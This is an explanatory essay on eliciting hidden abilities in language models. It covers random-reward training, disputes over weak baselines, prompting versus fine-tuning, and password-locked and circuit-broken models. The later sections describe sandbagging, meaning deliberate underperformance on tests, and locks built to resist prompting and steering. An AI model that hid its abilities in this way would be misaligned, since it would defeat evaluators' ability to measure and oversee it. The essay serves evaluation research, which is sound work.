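A weak prompt causes another problem when researchers use the score as the "before" figure in a training experiment. A dispute about this began in May 2025 with *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines the effect of wrong rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each of the model's attempts.

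They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an article by Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, gives the gains from the first release:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 24.6 |
| The model's own most common answer | 23.2 |
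| The correct answer, with one training problem | 21.4 |
| An incorrect answer | 21.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 19.8 |
| Pure chance | 15.8 |

Random rewards, unrelated to the mathematics, produced almost two thirds of the gain from correct rewards. In the paper's February 2026 revision, the share is about 74%, with gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. The effect was largely specific to Qwen models. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2.

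Random rewards surprisingly have an effect. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from changing a token's probability too far. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a limit of 20% of the token's probability in either direction. A token with a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and small random changes rarely reach either. A token with a probability of 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. If its probability falls below 68%, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. The upper limit has no effect because a probability can't reach 102%. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen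 whatever the model already does most often.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included reasoning by writing Python code without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards, and accuracy rose with it. Lambert reports that experiments without clipping fitted this account, but he does not consider the evidence conclusive. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, rather than teaching it anything from the rewards.

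If the training mostly makes the model use code more often, a prompt might do the same. Spurious Rewards tested this by adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." to the prompt, and the untrained model gained 15.0 points, nearly as much as random rewards had added in the first release.

### The audit of the starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that the score reported for the model before training was too low. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, another that trained a model on a single example, and three that rewarded a model for its own confidence. They compared each paper's pre-training score with figures published by Alibaba or by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and ran no models themselves.

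In most of the papers, the starting score was well below the figure Chandak and colleagues took as the standard. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in the better evaluation. The suspected causes were answers in the wrong format, weak extraction, unsuitable temperatures, short token limits and missing examples. Chandak and colleagues argued that fixing the prompt and settings could recover the lost points without training.

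*Spurious Rewards* started from about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Adding the first release's gains to 49% puts the model at 64.8% after random rewards and 73.6% after correct ones. Changing the starting score has a large effect on what is left:

| Starting score | Where it comes from | Gain to 64.8% (random) | Gain to 73.6% (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
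| 49% | *Spurious Rewards*, on MATH-500 | 15.8 | 24.6 |
| 55.4% | Alibaba, on the full MATH test, with four worked examples | 9.4 | 18.2 |
| 64.3% | Hochlehnert and colleagues, on MATH-500, with settings tuned for the model | 0.5 | 9.3 |

The bottom two rows show only how much the conclusion depends on the starting score. They don't measure what training added, because they subtract a score obtained in one setting from a score obtained in another, and the 55.4% comes from a different set of problems. The later version of the paper also changes the result. It reports larger gains, and if its starting score was also 49%, random rewards would end 6.1 points above 64.3% and correct rewards 13.8 points above it.

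#### An objection from a reader

A reader who commented on the audit had found the 55.4% figure in the original Qwen paper. That score was obtained with four worked examples in the prompt, so 49% without them seemed believable. The reader asked whether Alibaba was supposed to have got its own evaluation wrong as well.

The auditors replied that the 55.4% score was for the full MATH test and couldn't be compared with a score on MATH-500. They later pointed to two other papers, and these gave good evidence that 49% was low: *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo* measured the same untrained model on MATH-500 at 64.8% and 63.6%.

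The reader's other objection was harder to answer. Nobody had tested the trained models with the better evaluation, which might add about 15 points to every model and leave the gains from training unchanged. The auditors agreed that testing everything in one setup would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained weights. They mainly argued that if a change of settings can raise accuracy this much, a similar rise after training is weak evidence of better reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers' claims lacked enough evidence but had not been shown to be false, and the auditors agreed.

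The disagreement comes down to two unknowns. Suppose a poor prompt and grader cost the untrained model b points and the trained model t points. Then

measured gain = true gain + b − t

If 64.3% is correct for the untrained model, b is 15.3. t could also be 15.3, which would make the true gains 15.8 and 24.6. The bottom row of the table assumes t is zero.

With correct rewards, t is likely to be smaller than b. Training uses a particular prompt and rewards only answers that the grader can read, so it removes habits that lose points in that setup. This argument is weaker for random rewards, which don't depend on the grader's decisions.

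#### Better evidence on the same model

Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward training and compared the results with the untrained model's scores with and without the chat template. Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B well above its untrained score with the template, but mostly just brought it close to the 72.2% that the untrained model had reached without the template. This supports the auditors, since the training had largely removed a handicap that the template had created.

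The template may also explain the disputed 49%. When Wu and colleagues used the template and averaged the scores of 16 answers per problem, the untrained model scored 48.8%. The match makes a large error in the grading code less likely, though it doesn't prove that the template produced the original score.

Training with correct rewards does seem to raise scores on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, tuning the settings for each. The models scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, or 12 to 15 points above the untrained model's 64.3%. Wu and colleagues measured 72.2% for the untrained model, which would make the gain 4 to 7 points, though that comparison again mixes two setups. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9%, higher than all three.

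### A prompt made of filler text

The Spurious Rewards team then raised the untrained model's score by putting meaningless text before the problem, using the placeholder text that LaTeX produces for testing page layouts. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4% higher on MATH-500 than with Alibaba's default prompt. (The team appears to report gains in percentage points, as it does in its paper.) The model also scored higher with the placeholder text than with the prompts from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

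Chance can't explain a 19-point gain. With 500 problems per score and a starting score near 49%, the 95% interval on the difference would extend about 6 points either way, even without the extra precision from using the same problems for both scores. Trying many prompts and keeping the best would inflate the result somewhat, but by far less than 19 points.

Placeholder text contains no mathematics, so it can't have supplied the ability. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model already had whatever ability it showed with this prompt, and no one would have guessed the prompt in advance. An evaluator who tried ten sensible instructions and got similar scores might well have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

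The result also weakens any claim about what the random rewards taught the model. Nonsense in the prompt raised the score by more than random rewards did in the first release, and by nearly as much as they did in the revised one. But the result doesn't show why the default prompt scored lower. The filler might encourage code, make the text look less like a conversation, or help in some other way.

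### Had the model seen the problems before?

Wu and colleagues propose that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to zero and 2%.

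Those word-for-word completions are very hard to explain unless the problems were in the training data. It is less certain that memorisation explains the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues argue that the model already gave the memorised answers a high probability, and that clipping made them even more likely while the model learned the expected format.

To test this, they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. With correct rewards, its results improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable improvements that faded on the 10-step problems, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

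The new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations with decimal answers, and the model was much less sure of the digits it wrote. By the researchers' account of clipping, random rewards have little effect on tokens of middling probability, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. A fairer test would use new word problems that the model already answers confidently.

There is also some evidence that the model isn't simply recalling answers. According to Lambert, it stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in familiar benchmark problems, which it couldn't do from memorised answers alone. He suspects that Alibaba trained it on altered versions of the problems. The model could have seen both the originals and the variants and learned a method along with some of the answers.

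*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. But it treats a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had only started to use code more often, or to format its answers properly, would produce the same pattern.

Leakage can make the highest prompted score misleading. The 72.2% score is a better measure than 50.6% of how many MATH-500 problems the model can answer, but it may greatly overstate how well the model would do on mathematics it has never seen.

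### Scoring the same answers twice

Lyu avoids the problem of different setups by keeping the models' outputs fixed and changing only the extractor. Lyu compared each of four publicly released 7-billion-weight models, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with its base model. The tests were multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science, which are very different from the mathematics rewarded in training.

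When answers were scored with extractors copied from public code, the trained models beat the base models by an average of 22.5 points per comparison. When the same outputs were scored with an extractor that also accepted answers stated in ordinary text, the average gain was 4.0 points. The other 18.5 points, or 82% of the apparent gain, came from how the models formatted their answers. The base models put 26.6% of their readable answers in a box, compared with 58.3% for the trained models.

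Lyu checked the new extractor by having language models read a sample of the responses with the names of the models that wrote them hidden. This gave a share of 77%. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt helped only a little, lowering the share from 86% with a plain prompt to 79%. The main result covers only comparisons with a clear initial gain. Including every comparison with any gain or loss lowers the share to 75%.

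This correction does not apply to every test. On MATH-500, both the base and trained models already boxed nearly all their readable answers, so the extractor made almost no difference. A poor extractor is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the disputed 49%, and the chat template is a more likely cause. For a pair of larger models with 32 billion weights each, almost none of the gain was due to format.

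A weak prompted baseline makes the untrained model look less able than it is, and makes training appear to add points that a different prompt or grader would have recovered. To avoid both errors, an evaluator has to find the best prompt and settings for the untrained model before fine-tuning it, then score the two versions with an answer extractor that works on both.

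## What changing the weights can do that a prompt cannot

Even with the best possible prompt, a model may score lower than it would after fine-tuning, because a prompt changes only the model's input. The model's output can be written as f(θ, p, x), where θ is the weights, p is the prompt and x is the question. Trying new prompts changes p, but the function that turns text into answers stays the same. Fine-tuning changes that function by changing θ.

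The fact that a model's weights stay fixed during prompting doesn't by itself show that prompts are weaker than training, because how much a prompt can do depends on how the model processes it. A Python interpreter is also fixed, and it can carry out any calculation given the right code.

### What a prompt does to one layer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. The attention layers carry information from one token to another. For each token, an attention layer computes a score sⱼ for every token j that it can draw on. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, then uses the shares to average a set of vectors vⱼ, which are lists of numbers computed from the tokens:

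aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

t = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when someone puts an extra token, the prefix, in front of the text. The prefix has its own score and its own vector v₀. It adds one term to the bottom of the first fraction and leaves the top alone. If the prefix takes a share a₀, the new shares and the new output are

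a′ⱼ = (1 − a₀) aⱼ

t′ = a₀ v₀ + (1 − a₀) t

A one-token prefix reduces every original token's share of attention by the same fraction, so a token that had twice the share of another still does. The layer's output becomes the old output, scaled down, plus a multiple of a fixed vector. A longer prefix adds a mixture of several fixed vectors but still can't change the original tokens' relative shares. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that produce the attention scores.

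Suppose the text has three tokens for which exp(s) is 6, 3 and 1, and their vectors are just the numbers 1, 2 and 4. The prefix has an exp(s) of 10 and the value 8, and fine-tuning reverses the order of the scores:

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Prefix | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 60% | 30% | 10% | none | 1.6 |
| With the prefix | 30% | 15% | 5% | 50% | 4.8 |
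| After fine-tuning | 10% | 30% | 60% | none | 3.1 |

On this text, a prefix with a value of 4.6 instead of 8 could imitate the fine-tuning by giving an output of 3.1. But for a second text with the same scores and the values 4, 2 and 1, the original layer gives 3.1 and the fine-tuned layer gives 1.6, so fine-tuning has swapped which text gets the higher output. A prefix cannot do that, because it shrinks both outputs by the same factor and then adds the same amount to both.

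The proof covers prefix-tuning, a method that inserts learned vectors at every layer. A soft prompt has learned vectors only at the first layer, and an ordinary text prompt can use only the vectors of real tokens. A text prompt placed before the question therefore cannot do anything that no prefix can do.

### Selecting a skill and learning a new one

Petrov and colleagues tested the idea on very small transformers, where they knew exactly what the model had learned. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Accuracy was 85% when they trained all the weights and 0% when they trained only a prefix. The original model gave the largest shares of its attention to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that. The fine-tuned model could no longer sort in ascending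 order.

Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained another small model on four tasks, but the input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model picked the right one about a quarter of the time. With a prefix for one task, accuracy on that task rose to between 90% and 98%. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model, and adding a prefix was enough to correct that.

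A prefix could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, it reached 93% accuracy on sorting the digits and then adding one to each, a combination the model had never done in training. It reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurred. A shortage of adjustable numbers does not explain this failure. In a four-layer model, a form of fine-tuning that adjusted exactly as many numbers as a 12-token prefix reached 92% on the counting task, while the prefix got 0%.

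*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. In this account, a trained network starts from the mix of tasks in its training data and uses the prompt as evidence about which task it faces. Some target tasks don't fit this scheme, and only changing the weights can produce the best performance on them.

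An invented example shows why. Suppose a network has learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, all equally common. After h heads and t tails, its best estimate of the chance of another head is

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

A prompt containing 69 heads and 29 tails can prepare the network for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The network adds one to each count, so its estimate is 70/100. Now suppose that every coin in the test lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. A good predictor would never go above 80%, but a long enough run of heads pushes the network's estimate towards 100%, whatever flips the prompt contains. Fine-tuning on the new coins could teach it to stop at 80%.

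This is much harder to apply to a large language model. Nobody has a list of the skills a model acquired from trillions of words, so an evaluator can't look up whether a prompt can get the model to do a hacking task, as it can with sorting and adding one, or can't, as with counting.

### Where the proof stops

The formula fixes the shares only within one layer. A prefix that changes the first layer's output also changes the second layer's input, and therefore its scores. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the result with this restriction. Petrov and colleagues found that the effect on the next layer is still narrower than what fine-tuning can do. The score between two tokens gains one term that depends on the first token and another that depends on the second, but the part that depends on both together is only rescaled. For deeper networks, they give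 arguments and small experiments but no proof.

They also acknowledge that their proof may not cover a text prompt placed after the question, and that they mostly studied toy problems. The formula describes how the model processes a given text, so it doesn't cover the text a model adds when a prompt asks for a chain of thought. Prompts of this kind produced most of the gain on the HELM benchmarks.

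Fixed shares may not be what limits prefixes in practice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed language models' attention patterns considerably, and that longer prefixes changed them more, but that the models still performed badly. This is compatible with the formula, since a long prefix can take a large share of attention without altering the ratios among the other tokens, but it suggests that prefix-tuning has some other weakness as well.

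### Proofs that prompts can do almost anything

Several later proofs seem to contradict this. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by the same three researchers, shows that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai (2026) go further in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proving that an untrained one-layer network with random weights can approximate a broad class of functions given the right soft prompt.

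Hsu and Lai's construction shows how this is possible. The soft prompt makes the network behave like a standard statistical method that stores example inputs with their outputs. For a new input, the method averages the stored outputs, giving larger shares to the examples closest to that input. Attention already computes averages of this kind. The prefix still can't change how tokens in the question compare with each other, but this doesn't matter because the answer comes from the prefix.

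A network with random weights has no abilities for a prompt to bring out, so any ability it shows must come from the prompt itself. Such a prompt resembles the French–English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues exclude from their "reasonable" prompts. These proofs therefore give little evidence about whether an evaluator's prompts will reveal what a model learned in training.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove something similar for prompts made of ordinary tokens. They design one transformer that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program for a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes zeros and ones on two tapes. The transformer runs the program by writing out each step as a chain of thought, and the result depends on those written steps. A calculation that takes a computer n steps needs at most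 on the order of n log n written steps. But Qiu and colleagues chose the weights for this purpose, assumed exact arithmetic, and did not show that training on ordinary text produces such a model.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that text prompts of practical length can't make a transformer with fixed weights solve every task. Petrov and colleagues illustrate why with a vocabulary of 10 tokens. There are only 10 one-token prompts, but there are 10 billion ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, so no one-token prompt can produce most of those assignments.

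Yu and colleagues measure the probability that the model gives the required answer straight away, whereas Qiu and colleagues let it write out as many steps as it needs, so the two results don't conflict. Yu and colleagues also show that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. Prompts may be much easier to find in practice than in the worst case.

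### GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's training

METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 used 195 tasks in 12 groups, such as repairing broken servers, building small web services and answering difficult science questions with a browser. Questions and reasoning problems made up about 61% of the total score. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that limit, so a larger budget would probably not have changed them much.

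| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-4, with a demonstration in the prompt | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Better tools and a reward model | 38% ± 6 |

METR found that OpenAI's training produced about the same gain as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo, the previous generation, with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own improvements added the last 8 points, but that gain was not statistically significant. METR trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions.

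The 5% may be too low, since METR spent so little time on the base model's prompt. The simple scaffold had to find a command in each reply, so a model that understood the problem but wrote its commands in the wrong format would have made no progress. Wu and colleagues later showed that changing only the prompt's format could change a base model's score by more than 20 points. But METR noted that writing better prompts would also count as elicitation.

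The choice of tasks may have exaggerated the differences too. METR picked tasks of suitable difficulty for its agents, and it included some groups only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task. The scores would probably have been closer together on a wider range of tasks, with more that all the agents would pass or all would fail.

Other limits make METR's 8-point gain a poor guide to how much more the released model could do. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised training and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR didn't use human demonstrations to train the model that chose the actions. It also thought dangerous tasks might be further from what OpenAI had already trained for, which would leave more room for easy gains.

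The study does not show whether OpenAI's training taught GPT-4 how to repair servers or taught it to keep to a format and carry on after an error, so that it could use knowledge it already had. To tell these apart, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they know in advance, such as a password-locked one.

### Measuring improvements in training compute

METR's comparison between OpenAI's training and a whole new generation of model is a rough version of a measure that Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced in 2023. They call it the compute-equivalent gain. It states how much more computation a developer would have needed in the original training to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If S(C) is the score of a plain model trained with an amount of computation C, and an enhancement raises the score to S*, then

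gain = C′ / C, where S(C′) = S*

Suppose each tenfold increase in training computation adds 20 points on some test. An enhancement that adds 14 points then has a gain of 10^(14/20), or about 5, meaning it raises the score as much as training with five times the computation would.

Davidson and colleagues applied this to prompting methods, scaffolds and tools as well as fine-tuning. Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer or a thief with a copy of the weights could therefore improve the model substantially for a small fraction of what it cost to train.

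The figure applies only to one enhancement on one test. Training a model to use a calculator might equal a hundredfold increase in computation on arithmetic problems and do nothing for translation. The figure also depends on the starting score. A weak prompted baseline inflates the gain, and converting the gain into computation can turn a modest error into a large one. In the example above, 6 extra points would double the gain.

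### When prompting did as well or better

In November 2023, Microsoft researchers used a prompting method called Medprompt to get GPT-4, a general model, to outperform Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, while Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. For each question, Medprompt finds similar questions in a training set and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning written by GPT-4. It then runs the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer.

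Medprompt showed that a model could score well on medical questions without medical fine-tuning. But GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 are different models, so comparing their scores can't show whether prompting is better than fine-tuning. GPT-4 might have scored even higher with Medprompt after fine-tuning on medical questions.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Some runs improved the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO, and others by rewriting its prompts. The prompt-writing method, also called GEPA, runs the model on a few training tasks, then has a language model read the transcripts, identify what went wrong and propose a new prompt. It keeps any prompt that is the best so far on at least one task, so the search doesn't get stuck improving a single idea.

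The scores on separate test questions, in percent, were:

| Test | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating requests without exposing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
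| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of the six tests. It used at most 7,051 attempts per test, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. Reinforcement learning won on the sixth test, AIME-2025, by about two problems out of 30.

Each column shows the result of one method with a limited budget, so this doesn't contradict the inequality between the best prompt and the best combination of prompt and fine-tuning. Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers often use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts for this kind of training. GEPA also had more information, because it could use written feedback, such as error messages, while reinforcement learning received only a score for each attempt. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, but Agrawal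 and colleagues report a similar result when they trained the whole model.

The prompts help explain the large gains on the document tests. In one step of the HotpotQA system, the model writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first search's results. The starting prompt only named the inputs and the output. A version that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini explained that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and that the second should look for whatever is missing. A model that can already write search queries can follow this advice immediately, whereas reinforcement learning has to find the same strategy by trial and error.

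The advice also helped a second model. Prompts that GEPA developed entirely with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same six tests from 53.0% to 62.0%. It is debatable whether such prompts count as "reasonable", since they contain no answers to the test questions but do contain a strategy the model didn't use without them.

### Changing both at once

A more recent comparison, *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that the better method depends on the task. It tested two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. In one condition, the researchers had the model attempt each task several times, then fine-tuned its weights on the successful attempts. In another, they left the weights alone and had a program search for a better scaffold. The program could rewrite the prompts, the format of the tools, the feedback after each tool call and the rules for when to stop.

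On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the scaffold search matched the best result of weight training with far fewer attempts. On competition mathematics, it achieved almost nothing with the original weights, but the same kind of search began to work after a short period of weight training. Alternating between the two methods beat either one alone by 7.7 to 24.4 percentage points across mathematics, search questions and chess puzzles.

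Kim and colleagues report the best test score that each method reached during its run, which makes the scores somewhat too high, just as reporting the best of twenty prompts does. The contrast between search and mathematics is still informative, and it agrees with the GEPA results, where prompts did best on finding documents and training did best on AIME-2025. One possible reason is that a paragraph can explain how to search well, while a long calculation depends on many small habits that are hard to put into words. But the evidence comes from models with 2 to 8 billion weights, and GEPA's near tie on LiveBench-Math doesn't fit the pattern well.

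When prompt optimization is combined with weight training, the timing of the prompt revisions also matters. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) compares two ways of combining GEPA with reinforcement learning on a difficult version of HoVer. Writing the prompt first and then training the weights gave 18.7%, while revising the prompt throughout training gave 22.9%. A larger budget for writing the prompt before training didn't help, giving 18.5%.

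The trained model also did better with the prompt that had developed alongside it. In a further test, it scored 21.2% with that prompt and 17.9% with one written for the untrained model. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and then scores it with the old prompt may therefore conclude that the training added little, even though a new prompt would have shown a clear gain.

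## Tests on models whose hidden ability is known

Nobody knows how close any of the methods in these comparisons came to a model's limit. Researchers get around this with password-locked models, since they hid the ability themselves and can measure it. They score a model with the password and without it, then try to recover the higher score without using the password. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

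r = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 60% with it, and a method raises the score without the password to 50%, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 points, so r is 80%. The score with the password is usually called the ceiling, but r can slightly exceed 100% if fine-tuning also improves the model.

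### Building a locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues needed a strong source of answers and a weak one. For coding problems, the strong source was a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they had fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions. The weak source was Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. They trained it to imitate the strong one, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task. They then took the original DeepSeek model and trained it on both kinds of answer:

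| Prompt | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Problem with the password before and after it | The strong model's |
| Problem with a wrong password, or none | The weak model's |

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Wrong passwords, such as remarks about swordfish or the opening moves of a chess game, appeared in 80% of the weak examples. They taught the model to respond only to the correct password, rather than to any odd text around a problem.

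The researchers built locked models for four main tasks, and kept the problems used for locking, elicitation and scoring separate:

| Task | Problems | Good demonstrations came from | Result of fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling |
| Explaining why a program is wrong | 3,726 | Reference explanations | Well below the ceiling |
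| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | The answer key | Close to the ceiling, with a few hundred examples |

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example program can't teach a model to code, so the model must already have had the ability, as the researchers knew.

Multiple-choice questions needed far more examples, probably because a single letter carries little information and is easy to memorise. A correct letter is also weak evidence of which kind of answer the evaluator wants, since a weak model would pick it about a quarter of the time but would almost never write a long, correct program. The multiple-choice lock was also harder to get around with examples in the prompt, because each prompt used during locking contained a correctly answered question, and the model had learned to answer badly after seeing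 one.

The low result for explanations of faulty code came from the demonstrations. The strong model had learned this task partly through reinforcement learning, and its explanations scored higher than the locked model could by imitating the reference explanations. When the researchers used the strong model's explanations as demonstrations instead, the locked model came very close to the ceiling.

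Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, also kept the locked models' scores down, though these models still outscored Llama 7B. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, because those tests relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

One result suggests the locks were somewhat fragile. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on the weak model's answers, which it was already imitating, slightly raised its score. This effect was too small to explain the main results, but it means that a small gain after training needn't come from the content of the demonstrations.

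### Unlocking one ability with examples of another

An evaluator may have good examples for only part of what a model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case by fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one area and scoring the model on others. In mathematics, examples from one topic or one level of difficulty unlocked the rest completely. A model locked on both coding and mathematics recovered both abilities after training on only one. On the exam questions, transfer varied by subject.

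Transfer was about as strong when each area had its own password. But those locks were weaker from the start, especially where the areas were hard to tell apart, so this test is less demanding than it sounds.

One explanation is that locking teaches a general habit of answering badly, and that a few good answers in any area are enough to break it. The lock also spread across subjects, as models without the password answered badly even in subjects that the researchers had left out of the locking. If a single habit also held back many abilities in ordinary models, an evaluator could reveal a dangerous ability with harmless examples. If an ordinary model fails at chemistry and hacking for different reasons, the evaluator would need to work on each separately.

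### Rewards without demonstrations

For tasks where nobody can write a good answer but a program can recognise one, Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning that started from the locked model's own poor attempts. In one method, expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems, the evaluator keeps the best 64 answers, and the model trains on them. If fewer than 64 answers are correct, the evaluator fills the remaining places with wrong ones chosen at random. The researchers repeated this process 50 times.

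Its success therefore depends heavily on how often the locked model answers correctly by luck. At a success rate of 10%, about 64 of the 640 answers are correct, so nearly all of the 64 answers the model trains on are correct. At 1%, only about 6 are correct, so the other 58 it trains on are wrong. At zero, the model trains only on wrong answers and has no correct examples to learn from.

Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining faulty code, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. Iterated DPO, a related method that trains on pairs of answers with different scores, did too. Recovery was worse on mathematics, where Pythia-1B is very bad, and a model locked to produce random tokens didn't recover at all. Fine-tuning on a few answers from a somewhat better model before using rewards often gave high scores more quickly.

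*Exploration Hacking* (2026) found a sharper difference between the two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning restored a strongly locked model's coding ability in about 100 training steps, but reinforcement learning did not.

### A lock that changes the model's internal states

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Steering adds a fixed vector to these activations while the model runs, without changing its weights.

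The researchers tested ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind that they designed. An ordinary lock trains only the model's output. The model's internal state may be much the same with or without the password until a late step selects the good answer or the bad one, so a prompt that influences that step can undo the lock. The tougher models had a second round of training, called circuit-breaking, which makes the internal state without the password differ from the state with it, so the later steps lack what they need to produce a good answer. Developers use the same technique to make models resist harmful requests.

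Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. When the circuit-broken models had to write code, only fine-tuning recovered their ability. Combining methods appeared to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

An evaluator who had tested prompts only on multiple-choice questions would have concluded that prompting was enough. The difference may come from the length of the answers. A multiple-choice answer requires only one correct letter, whereas a program requires hundreds of tokens in a row, and the disruption affects every one of them.

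The score that prompting recovers from a locked model depends on the strength of the lock as well as the quality of the prompt, so prompting's success on the ordinary locks is weaker evidence than it seems. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their own locked models a poor test of clever prompts because they made no special effort to make the locks resist such prompts.

#### The same models, tested again

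Two later papers tested the models that the *Elicitation Game* team had released. Both use the word "sandbagging" in their titles, which means deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, measured the following scores on versions of Mistral, an open French model (in percent):

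| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
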